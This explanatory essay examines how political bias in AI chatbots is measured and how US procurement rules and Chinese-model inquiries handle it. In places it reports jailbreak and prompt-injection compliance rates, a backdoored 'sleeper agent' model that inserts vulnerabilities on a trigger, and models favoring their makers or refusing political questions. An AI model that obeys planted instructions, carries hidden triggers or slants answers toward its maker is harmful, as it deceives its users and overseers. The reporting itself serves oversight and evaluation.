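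Researchers could score AI answers in the same way by asking people whether each answer is fair. The leniency term would account for people who call everything unfair, and the viewpoint terms for people who approve of whatever suits their side. A high *i*ₙ would mean that both sides consider the answer fair.

Some evidence suggests that the method is valid for notes. In survey experiments, Wojcik and colleagues found that the notes it selected improved people's understanding of misleading posts. When the company used the method on the live platform, people who saw a note were less likely to share the post. Approval from both sides would be less informative for AI answers, because an answer could earn it by being vague or by repeating a false claim that both parties believe.

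The results also depend on which disagreements the algorithm can represent. X's scoring places raters on a single dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters differ on at least two dimensions. One is left-right politics, and the paper interprets the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left and right, X published 71.5 percent of those that divided raters least on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most.

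Some of those unpublished notes may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have published them. But their result is also a problem for party-balanced panels. A panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still consist mostly of people who trust institutions, and they might see no slant in an answer about vaccines that others would find one-sided.

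### Using AI models as judges

Having people rate thousands of answers is expensive, so researchers often use AI models instead. The models' ratings can closely match people's average ratings. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) compared models' partisanship scores for 250 news segments with people's average scores. Scores from OpenAI, xAI and Google models each accounted for 82 to 84 percent of the variation in the human scores, even though earlier studies had found different political leanings in these models. Scores from Meta and DeepSeek models accounted for about 75 percent.

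AI judges did less well on AI-written answers in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The average rating from three AI judges had a correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings, which accounts for about 39 percent of the variation in those ratings. This was a difficult test because the researchers had chosen answers on which the AI judges tended to disagree. The slant of a chatbot's answer may also be subtler than that of a television segment.

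AI judges have offsets too, like the Democrats and Republicans in the example. In *Poli-Bias*, a second judge scored the models 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than the first did on a 0-to-15 scale, but the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. Their scores also led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 statistical comparisons.

The choice of judge matters more on some topics than on others. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two AI judges' scores for answers about gun control correlated at only 0.40. One result for Grok changed sign depending on the judge, because the two scored one-word answers differently. On climate change, the judges most often disagreed about whether a model that states the scientific consensus as fact is taking a position. People disagree about that too, and a better judge wouldn't settle it. Both judges were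 also among the six systems the researchers tested.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the use of unvalidated AI judges. The paper gives its own judge the easier task of rating how strongly each answer agrees or disagrees with a statement, and leaves the political interpretation to a statistical model. It also analyzes refusals separately from slant, since a refusal gives the judge no opinion to score.

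### Whether AI judges react to names

AI judges may react to source cues as people do. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement. Without source information, their average agreement was above 90 percent. This may only mean that models tend to write things that other models endorse, and agreement is not a rating of slant.

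The agreement scores fell when the researchers attributed the statements to "a person from China." The score for DeepSeek's model fell most, by about 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. On that topic, Grok's score fell by 14 points and the OpenAI model's by less than 3, while the drop for Mistral's model was not statistically reliable.

One example suggests that the lower scores for Chinese authors reflect expectations about their views, not simply a bias against them. DeepSeek's model gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to a person from China. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Whatever the cause, a model whose scores change this much with the author's nationality can't judge text reliably when given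 that information.

In another study, people reacted to labels much more than AI models did. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people and three models rate the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. The labels attributed the comments to a human, an AI or a combination of the two, and one group saw no label. People rated the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when the label attributed them to a human and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings hardly changed with the label.

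These results are compatible, because the studies used different labels and topics. Nahar and colleagues deliberately chose fairly neutral topics, and none of their labels named a country or party, so their study doesn't show that AI judges would ignore a label such as "written by a Chinese model" on an answer about Taiwan.

Telling a judge to ignore the source may not be enough. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same content attributed to different outlets, and asked which story met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently preferred certain outlets. In a test with real news stories, telling the models to disregard the source was largely ineffective. It is safer to remove the outlet's name, as researchers do with human raters.

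An AI judge might also favor the company that made it. Finke and Casper's main experiment gives some reason for concern. They asked 21 models about 206 negative news stories. After accounting for general differences between models and stories, they found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favorably than those of other companies. They found no such tendency in models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

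The AI models that scored these answers were also tested for partiality. No judge reliably gave more favorable scores to answers about its own company. On a scale where 1 would be complete partiality, the estimates for judges ranged from −0.005 to 0.016, compared with 0.148 for xAI's models when answering questions. But the judges' input identified only the company in the news story, not the model that had written the answer, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would favor an answer identified as coming from its own company's model.

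### Which claims ratings can support

Blinded ratings can support a ranking of models if the models answer the same questions and different groups of raters put them in the same order. In the constructed example, one can say that X's answers are further left than Y's without knowing where the middle is.

Ratings can also show whether a model has changed, but comparing this year's ratings with last year's is risky because the raters may have changed too. If Democrats rated model X −0.4 last year and rate a new version −0.4 this year, the model may be unchanged, or the model and the raters may both have shifted. To find out, researchers should save last year's answers and have this year's raters judge both sets without knowing which is which. If the raters now give the old answers −0.1, the new version is 0.3 points further left. Researchers using an AI judge should score both sets with the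 same version of the judge, since an update could change its offset.

People can identify unequal treatment without agreeing on what is neutral. If a model describes one country's attack as a crime and an identical attack by another country as a security operation, it has treated them differently, whichever description is better. But models also vary their answers for no political reason. To account for this, *Poli-Bias* included fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, for comparison. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than these comparison countries, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale. That difference is better evidence of political bias than the total score, much of which came from ordinary inconsistency.

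None of these methods can show that a model is neutral. Even a corrected score of −0.1 depends on the choice of anchor. Rather than call its model neutral, a company could report that Democrats and Republicans both placed the model's answers within 0.1 points of a particular text, and say who chose the text and which questions it used. If the company also published the ratings, critics who preferred a different anchor could have similar raters judge their text and recalculate the scores.

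## How disputed perceptions of bias affect public oversight

The US government wants the language models it buys to be politically neutral, but no rating method can certify that a model is. Officials who enforce such a rule have to rely on users' complaints, companies' own tests and their impressions of a model's maker.

Partisan perceptions could distort this oversight in four ways:

- Complaints reflect who is angry as well as what is wrong.
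- Each side excuses a model it considers its own.
- Politicians use accusations of bias to put pressure on developers.
- Disputes about slant draw attention away from other harms.

Researchers have demonstrated only parts of this for AI. The rest is inference from news media, social networks and a few government decisions.

### The order against "woke" AI

The main American case began on July 23, 2025, when Donald Trump signed the order published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles":

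- **Truth-seeking:** The model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** The model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

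The neutrality principle allows partisan judgments if the developer discloses them, for example by publishing the model's standing instructions. This part of the principle covers only intentional slant, not slant that a model picks up from its training data. But the principle also requires the model to be neutral, without mentioning intent, so a company whose model leans left by accident could argue that it complies, and an official could argue that it doesn't.

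The order cites three failures. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for images. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third produced the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Two of the three involved images, although the order's requirements apply to models that generate text.

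### What vendors have to provide

On December 11, 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought gave agencies their instructions in a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo kept both principles but dropped the reference to DEI.

Under the memo, agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles. Results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, are on a longer list that agencies may request when they think a particular use calls for it, so Reuters overstated the requirement when it described the memo as a mandate for vendors to measure political bias. That list also covers any training that took place outside the United States and any changes made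 to comply with foreign regulations.

Users' reports therefore have an official role. The vendor's feedback channel can be as simple as a general inbox. Agencies also had until March 11, 2026 to create a process for their own users to report outputs that violate the principles. But the memo has no method for checking whether a report is right, and no rule for how many reports should trigger a test. An agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct an identified violation, and the order makes the vendor pay for removing the model.

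### How agencies applied the rules in 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) went further than the budget office's minimum. Its contract clause, issued in May, requires contractors to test for systematic ideological, demographic or viewpoint bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and to confirm every year that the model still complies. They must also sort and address users' reports. If a contractor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the product and record the failure in the contractor's performance history. The clause does not cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organizations run most of the department's laboratories.

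By contrast, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, removed the order's phrase about DEI from its proposed AI contract clause. The phrase was in the March draft but not the June one, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among those with major complaints about the June version, including its "unbiased AI principles."

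GSA published its final clause in the fall, and it took effect on October 19. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency removed a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" and most mentions of the principles. It also limited what a contractor can owe for removing a model to 25 percent of the affected order. Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias.

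| Document | What it requires of the model | Who tests for political bias |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Truth-seeking, and no manipulation in favor of "dogmas such as DEI" | Left to later guidance |
| Budget office memo, December 2025 | The same principles without the mention of DEI | The vendor, if an agency asks for results |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No systematic favoring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | The contractor, at least once a year |
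| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy, science and objectivity | The government, if it chooses |

### What supporters and critics want

Supporters of the order argue that a government paying for a model can reasonably refuse one that falsifies history. The order describes AI as a growing source of information for Americans of all ages, and says it does not seek to regulate what private buyers use. MeriTalk reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, has also alleged that building DEI into models could lead to "algorithmic discrimination." Civil rights groups use the same phrase for models that treat minorities worse, so both sides worry about unequal treatment but disagree about who suffers it.

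Critics say the rules set a standard nobody can apply. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to delete the principles from the June draft. The groups pointed out that the draft didn't explain how to measure qualities such as "objectivity," but would have let the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance. An administration could then pass or fail a model for political reasons, and developers might change their models to avoid the risk.

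The final clause met part of this objection. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, reacted with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content," a term the clause doesn't define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that it is hard to object to testing for bias, but people could understand "ideological content" in very different ways.

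Other critics find the policy too weak. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the budget office memo a good starting point but objects that vendors evaluate themselves and that agencies must update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable." Most major developers already had contracts. These critics and the EPIC coalition want opposite things from enforcement, but a rule that specified how to test for bias would serve both better.

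### When complaints measure anger

The best-known precedent for misleading complaints of bias comes from newspapers and television. Watts, Domke and colleagues (1999) studied the American presidential elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996 in *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns*. More of the public came to believe that the news media favored liberals, but coverage of the candidates was about equally favorable to both sides. The belief rose along with news reports about media bias, in which conservative politicians and commentators made most of the accusations. A study of three elections can't firmly establish the cause, and balanced treatment of candidates doesn't rule out bias in the choice of stories, but the findings suggest that public suspicion can grow without a change in coverage.

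In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warnings about ChatGPT made people in both parties more likely to see a bias against their side, and harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* notes that most people who received no warning had no strong opinion about the political bias of language models. Politicians may therefore have plenty of room to shape such opinions, and both sides have already started. Elon Musk has blamed left-wing bias on "woke" training data, while prominent Democrats have warned that models repeat human prejudices about race and sex.

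Nobody has shown that complaints to agencies follow the same pattern, but a hypothetical example shows how they could mislead an agency if they did. Suppose that 10,000 Democrats and 10,000 Republicans each ask a government chatbot one political question, and that 2 percent of the answers in each group are unfair to the user's side. Each group then receives 200 unfair answers. If Republicans report 40 percent of theirs and Democrats report 10 percent, the agency gets 80 complaints from Republicans and 20 from Democrats, although the chatbot treats both groups equally. If 1 percent of the Republicans who received fair answers also complain, the agency gets another 98 complaints, and more than half of all Republican complaints are about fair answers.

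Unequal outcomes can similarly give a misleading impression of bias, even when nobody exaggerates. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Twitter later suspended far more of the pro-Trump users than the pro-Biden ones, but the pro-Trump users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans judged the sites' quality. A rule against misinformation that ignored politics would therefore have produced unequal suspensions too. The difference in suspensions is not enough to show that Twitter was biased, though the study doesn't rule that out.

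An impartial chatbot will correct one party's claims more often if that party's users submit more false ones. To detect bias, an auditor therefore has to compare how the chatbot treats equally accurate claims from each side.

Complaints find real faults, sometimes before any researcher does. Ordinary users noticed that Google's Gemini was producing historically false images, such as Founding Fathers who weren't white, and the error was clear without a panel of raters. A complaint can be good evidence that something went wrong once, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often it happens or to whom.

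### Excusing a friendly model

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found in a survey that partisans are more lenient toward AI answers that lean their way. Officials may show the same leniency when they enforce rules, but this is an inference based mainly on the treatment of xAI's Grok.

A coalition that included Hickok's own organization warned the budget office that buying Grok violated Trump's order. It cited Grok answers promoting the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and others questioning how many people were killed in the Holocaust. These answers are inaccurate as well as slanted, so they fall under both principles. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh." But Hickok found that, as of March 2026, the administration was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Defense Department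 platform that serves more than three million people.

Political favoritism is one of several possible explanations for this. The budget office was lenient toward all existing contracts, not just xAI's. Grok also cost each agency only 42 cents for 18 months, and the order allows exceptions for national security systems. Musk and Trump had fallen out before xAI signed its contract in September 2025, which somewhat weakens the case for favoritism. Showing favoritism would require evidence that the same officials took a similar complaint about another company's model more seriously.

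Complaints of bias can also counter leniency. Officials may overlook the faults of a model that favors their side, but their opponents have good reason to look for them. Opponents can do this only if they know which models the government is using. Hickok notes that the public often can't tell which models agencies have deployed, or what testing the agencies did first.

### Accusations as pressure on developers

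Politicians have clearly put pressure on AI companies over slant, since the order made federal contracts depend on it. It is much less clear whether companies have changed their models' politics in response.

In the best test so far, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements about economic and social issues, and the Pew Research Center's typology quiz has 16 questions that sort people into groups from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative." The researchers asked each question in a new chat, ran it three times and used the most common response. If a chatbot declined, they asked up to five more times. They copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado, which let them compare the new results with older ones.

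Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved noticeably to the right, and that result depended on the quiz. Pew's quiz placed it on the left, as an "establishment liberal." ChatGPT and Meta's Llama still leaned left. Gemini refused to answer any of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version had.

Grok's shift to the right seems to have come from its owner, Elon Musk. In July 2025 a user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilization was, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. A *New York Times* analysis cited by Brookings found that Grok's answers moved right on more than half of a set of political questions between the May and July versions. An owner can evidently change a model's answers quickly, so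 other companies could probably do the same if they wanted to please the government.

The absence of change elsewhere is only modest evidence that developers resisted. Brookings ran its test before agencies had written the order into their contracts, so the financial pressure had barely begun. A company that fears accusations from both parties might also train its model to refuse political questions, as Anthropic may have done with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a left–right score would not capture that change. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the months after the order. The timing suggests the order may have influenced them, but customers and researchers were also asking for such tests.

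Two conservative chatbots in the study also show how a company could pass a test without changing much of what people read. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, though its answers to 42.5 percent of the questions varied across the three attempts. But when the *Washington Post* asked it for short arguments the following year, Arya argued for the left far more often than for the right. Although the *Post* may have tested a different version, training a model to choose conservative quiz answers is probably easier than changing how it argues. Truth Search, from Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, and still scored as liberal on both quizzes.

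Supporters of the order can reply that oversight is meant to put pressure on companies. If models lean left, as blinded raters from both parties have reported, it is useful for a customer to demand a correction. The EPIC coalition worries that the demand doesn't set a fixed standard. A company can tell when it has reduced a measured difference in how its model treats the two parties, but if it is told to remove "ideological content," it has to guess what the current administration dislikes, and guess again after the next election. Even the softened GSA clause leaves some room for this, as Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will, though much less than the drafts did.

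### Whether slant crowds out other harms

Regulators who spend time on political slant have less time for privacy, security and discrimination. A Brookings commentary on Trump's executive orders contrasts them with Joe Biden's, in which Biden warned that careless use of AI had worsened existing inequities and caused new kinds of discrimination. Trump described Biden's approach as "toxic" ideology and presented the new policy as its reversal.

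Some practical changes fit this account. Hickok reports that soon after Trump returned to office, the government removed information about its uses of AI from a public website. At the start of 2025, it had listed 2,133 uses outside the military and intelligence agencies. The administration later kept the requirement to publish such a list, but missed its own November 2025 deadline.

None of this shows that the argument about slant caused the neglect. An administration that cared little about discrimination by AI might have dropped the subject anyway. The contracts also provide some evidence against displacement. The Energy Department's instructions require an assessment of civil rights, privacy and cybersecurity before a purchase, and its bias tests cover demographic groups as well as ideologies. GSA's successive drafts contained less political wording and more precise protections for government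 data. Displacement is therefore the least well supported of the four distortions. Testing it would require a record of how many staff, hearings and audits agencies devoted to each kind of harm before and after the order.

### Chinese models and the question of origin

Concerns about slant, security and national origin are easiest to confuse in policy on Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The report compares the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. The foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's version (2026) warns that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained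 it.

However, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) lists the inquiry's topics as the models' origin, data and training, the possible copying of American models, and how companies acquire them. Slant was not a main subject. The inquiry studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to assist guests and hosts and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). How a model answers questions about Taiwan matters little for these tasks.

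The government has separately measured slant in AI models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. In security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their tasks.

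Other people can repeat these measurements. But the testers looked only for China's narratives. A model could repeat American government claims just as uncritically without losing points, so the result shows that DeepSeek is more slanted toward Beijing but doesn't show whether it is more slanted overall. The testers also work for the U.S. government, which has a stake in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

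The concerns about Chinese models rest on quite different grounds:

| Concern | Basis | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating Chinese government claims | Measured content | Asking all models the same questions, including ones about American claims |
| Obeying malicious instructions | Measured security | The same attacks on every model |
| Strong hacking ability with removable safeguards | Measured security | The same tests on every downloadable model |
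| User data reaching China | Security, depending on who runs the model | Checking where messages go |
| Rising prices or withdrawn access | Dependence on a foreign supplier | License terms and the cost of switching |
| Hidden behavior that tests miss | Mostly origin | No ordinary test |

The chairmen report that NIST called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model yet for cyberattacks, and that anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The danger is serious, but it would be the same if an American company had released the model. The committees accept that running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, substantially reduces the risk to data. Dependence on Chinese models is also a problem, since DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

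The worry about hidden behavior is the hardest to assess. One of the report's findings is that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to write safe code until a particular cue appeared and then to insert vulnerabilities. But if passing tests can't show that a model is safe, any decision about it depends on how much one trusts its maker. Deciding on that basis may be sensible for a power grid, where a single failure could be disastrous, but it is much harder to justify for restaurant listings.

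Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include having the government systematically evaluate Chinese models and barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. If the ban applied regardless of the evaluations, it would be based on the models' origin rather than the results.

GSA's rules no longer depend only on where a model was made. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States, and would have barred contractors from using any others. The June draft replaced this with a preference for models that American companies develop and run without foreign control. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that under the final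 clause, prime contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control terms on to subcontractors for models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Models with only their weights public don't qualify for this exemption. The distinction makes sense if the concern is hidden behavior, because outsiders can inspect how a fully open model learned what it does.

*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the inquiry politically driven and attribute it to fear of losing technological dominance. They may be right about the motive, but that would not make the security measurements wrong. Likewise, Beijing's interest in selling its models does not make Airbnb's reasons for using them bad.

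### The case for partisan scrutiny

Oversight arguably needs partisan suspicion, which this section has so far treated as a source of error. Testing a chatbot for slant takes time, and people with no stake in the result have little reason to check whether it describes two senators' scandals in the same tone. Partisans will do this without pay. Courts rely on the same principle when they let each side search for weaknesses in the other's case.

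Considerable evidence supports this, as suspicion has repeatedly led people to look for problems that turned out to exist. Conservatives publicized Gemini's false images. They also complained for years that chatbots leaned left, and blinded raters from both parties later saw the same lean. Groups critical of Trump collected the examples against Grok. Chinese censorship is well documented partly because American institutions wanted to find it.

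People who suspect a chatbot of bias can keep testing it until they find an example. A partisan who asks 50 questions and publishes only the worst answer gives a false impression of the other 49, even though the published answer is real. Courts address this problem by having someone other than the advocates decide, under rules that both sides know in advance. Federal purchasing lacks this separation, because the administration that makes the accusation can also choose the benchmark and end the contract. The two political parties also have unequal resources, since only one controls the government at a time.

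Partisan scrutiny is therefore valuable for choosing what to investigate. It is a bad way to reach a verdict.

### Complaints as leads, tests as decisions

An agency could keep that division with rules that are mostly available already. It would first record each complaint with the exact prompt, answer and model version, then publish the log with personal details removed. Hickok recommends a public reporting system of this kind because, under current rules, the vendor often receives the complaint and decides how to handle it.

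Staff would next repeat the prompt, say 20 times. If the unfair answer appears only once, the user may have been unlucky. Fifteen appearances would mean the fault is systematic for that prompt. Complaints about factual errors, such as a wrong date or quotation, can end here, because the agency can check the record and ask for a correction without measuring anyone's perceptions.

An agency checking a claim of political slant needs to test more than the prompts that provoked complaints, because those prompts are not typical. Suppose users complain that a chatbot declines to explain the benefits of Republican bills. The agency writes 400 pairs of matching requests about Republican and Democratic bills, mostly on subjects nobody has complained about. Before running the test, it announces that it will act if the refusal rates clearly differ by more than 5 percentage points.

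| Result | Republican requests refused | Democratic requests refused | Difference (95 percent interval) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint not supported | 24 (6%) | 20 (5%) | 1 point (−2 to 4) | Publish and close |
| Complaint supported | 72 (18%) | 20 (5%) | 13 points (9 to 17) | Require a fix, then retest |

Refusals are easy to count. To compare tone or strength of argument, the agency would need blinded ratings from members of both parties who also don't know what the complaint was about. Both tests measure only unequal treatment, which avoids much of the EPIC coalition's objection to undefined neutrality. People could still disagree about whether two requests match.

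Each party could write half of the questions. Partisans could then put their suspicion to use, and neither party could complain that the other had chosen only easy topics. Every vendor's model, including the ones officials like, should get the same questions. Tests of Chinese models should also include American models, with the names hidden, and ask about both governments' claims. The agency should report security results separately.

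Under current rules, the Energy Department can ask contractors for summary results and GSA can run its own assessments, but neither clause requires anyone to publish the results. Companies might object that publishing the questions would let competitors train their models to pass. The agency could keep some questions secret until the round of testing is over, then release them and write new ones. Brookings also wants a shared standard that outsiders can use, because companies disclose too little about their own tests for anyone to check them.

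Such a system would be slower than acting on complaints and would cost more than letting vendors evaluate their own models. An agency could reserve it for models that many people use or that answer the public directly, and suspend a model at once when a complaint reveals an immediate danger. Complaints about political slant are rarely that urgent, so the agency can usually take a few weeks to check whether they are true.
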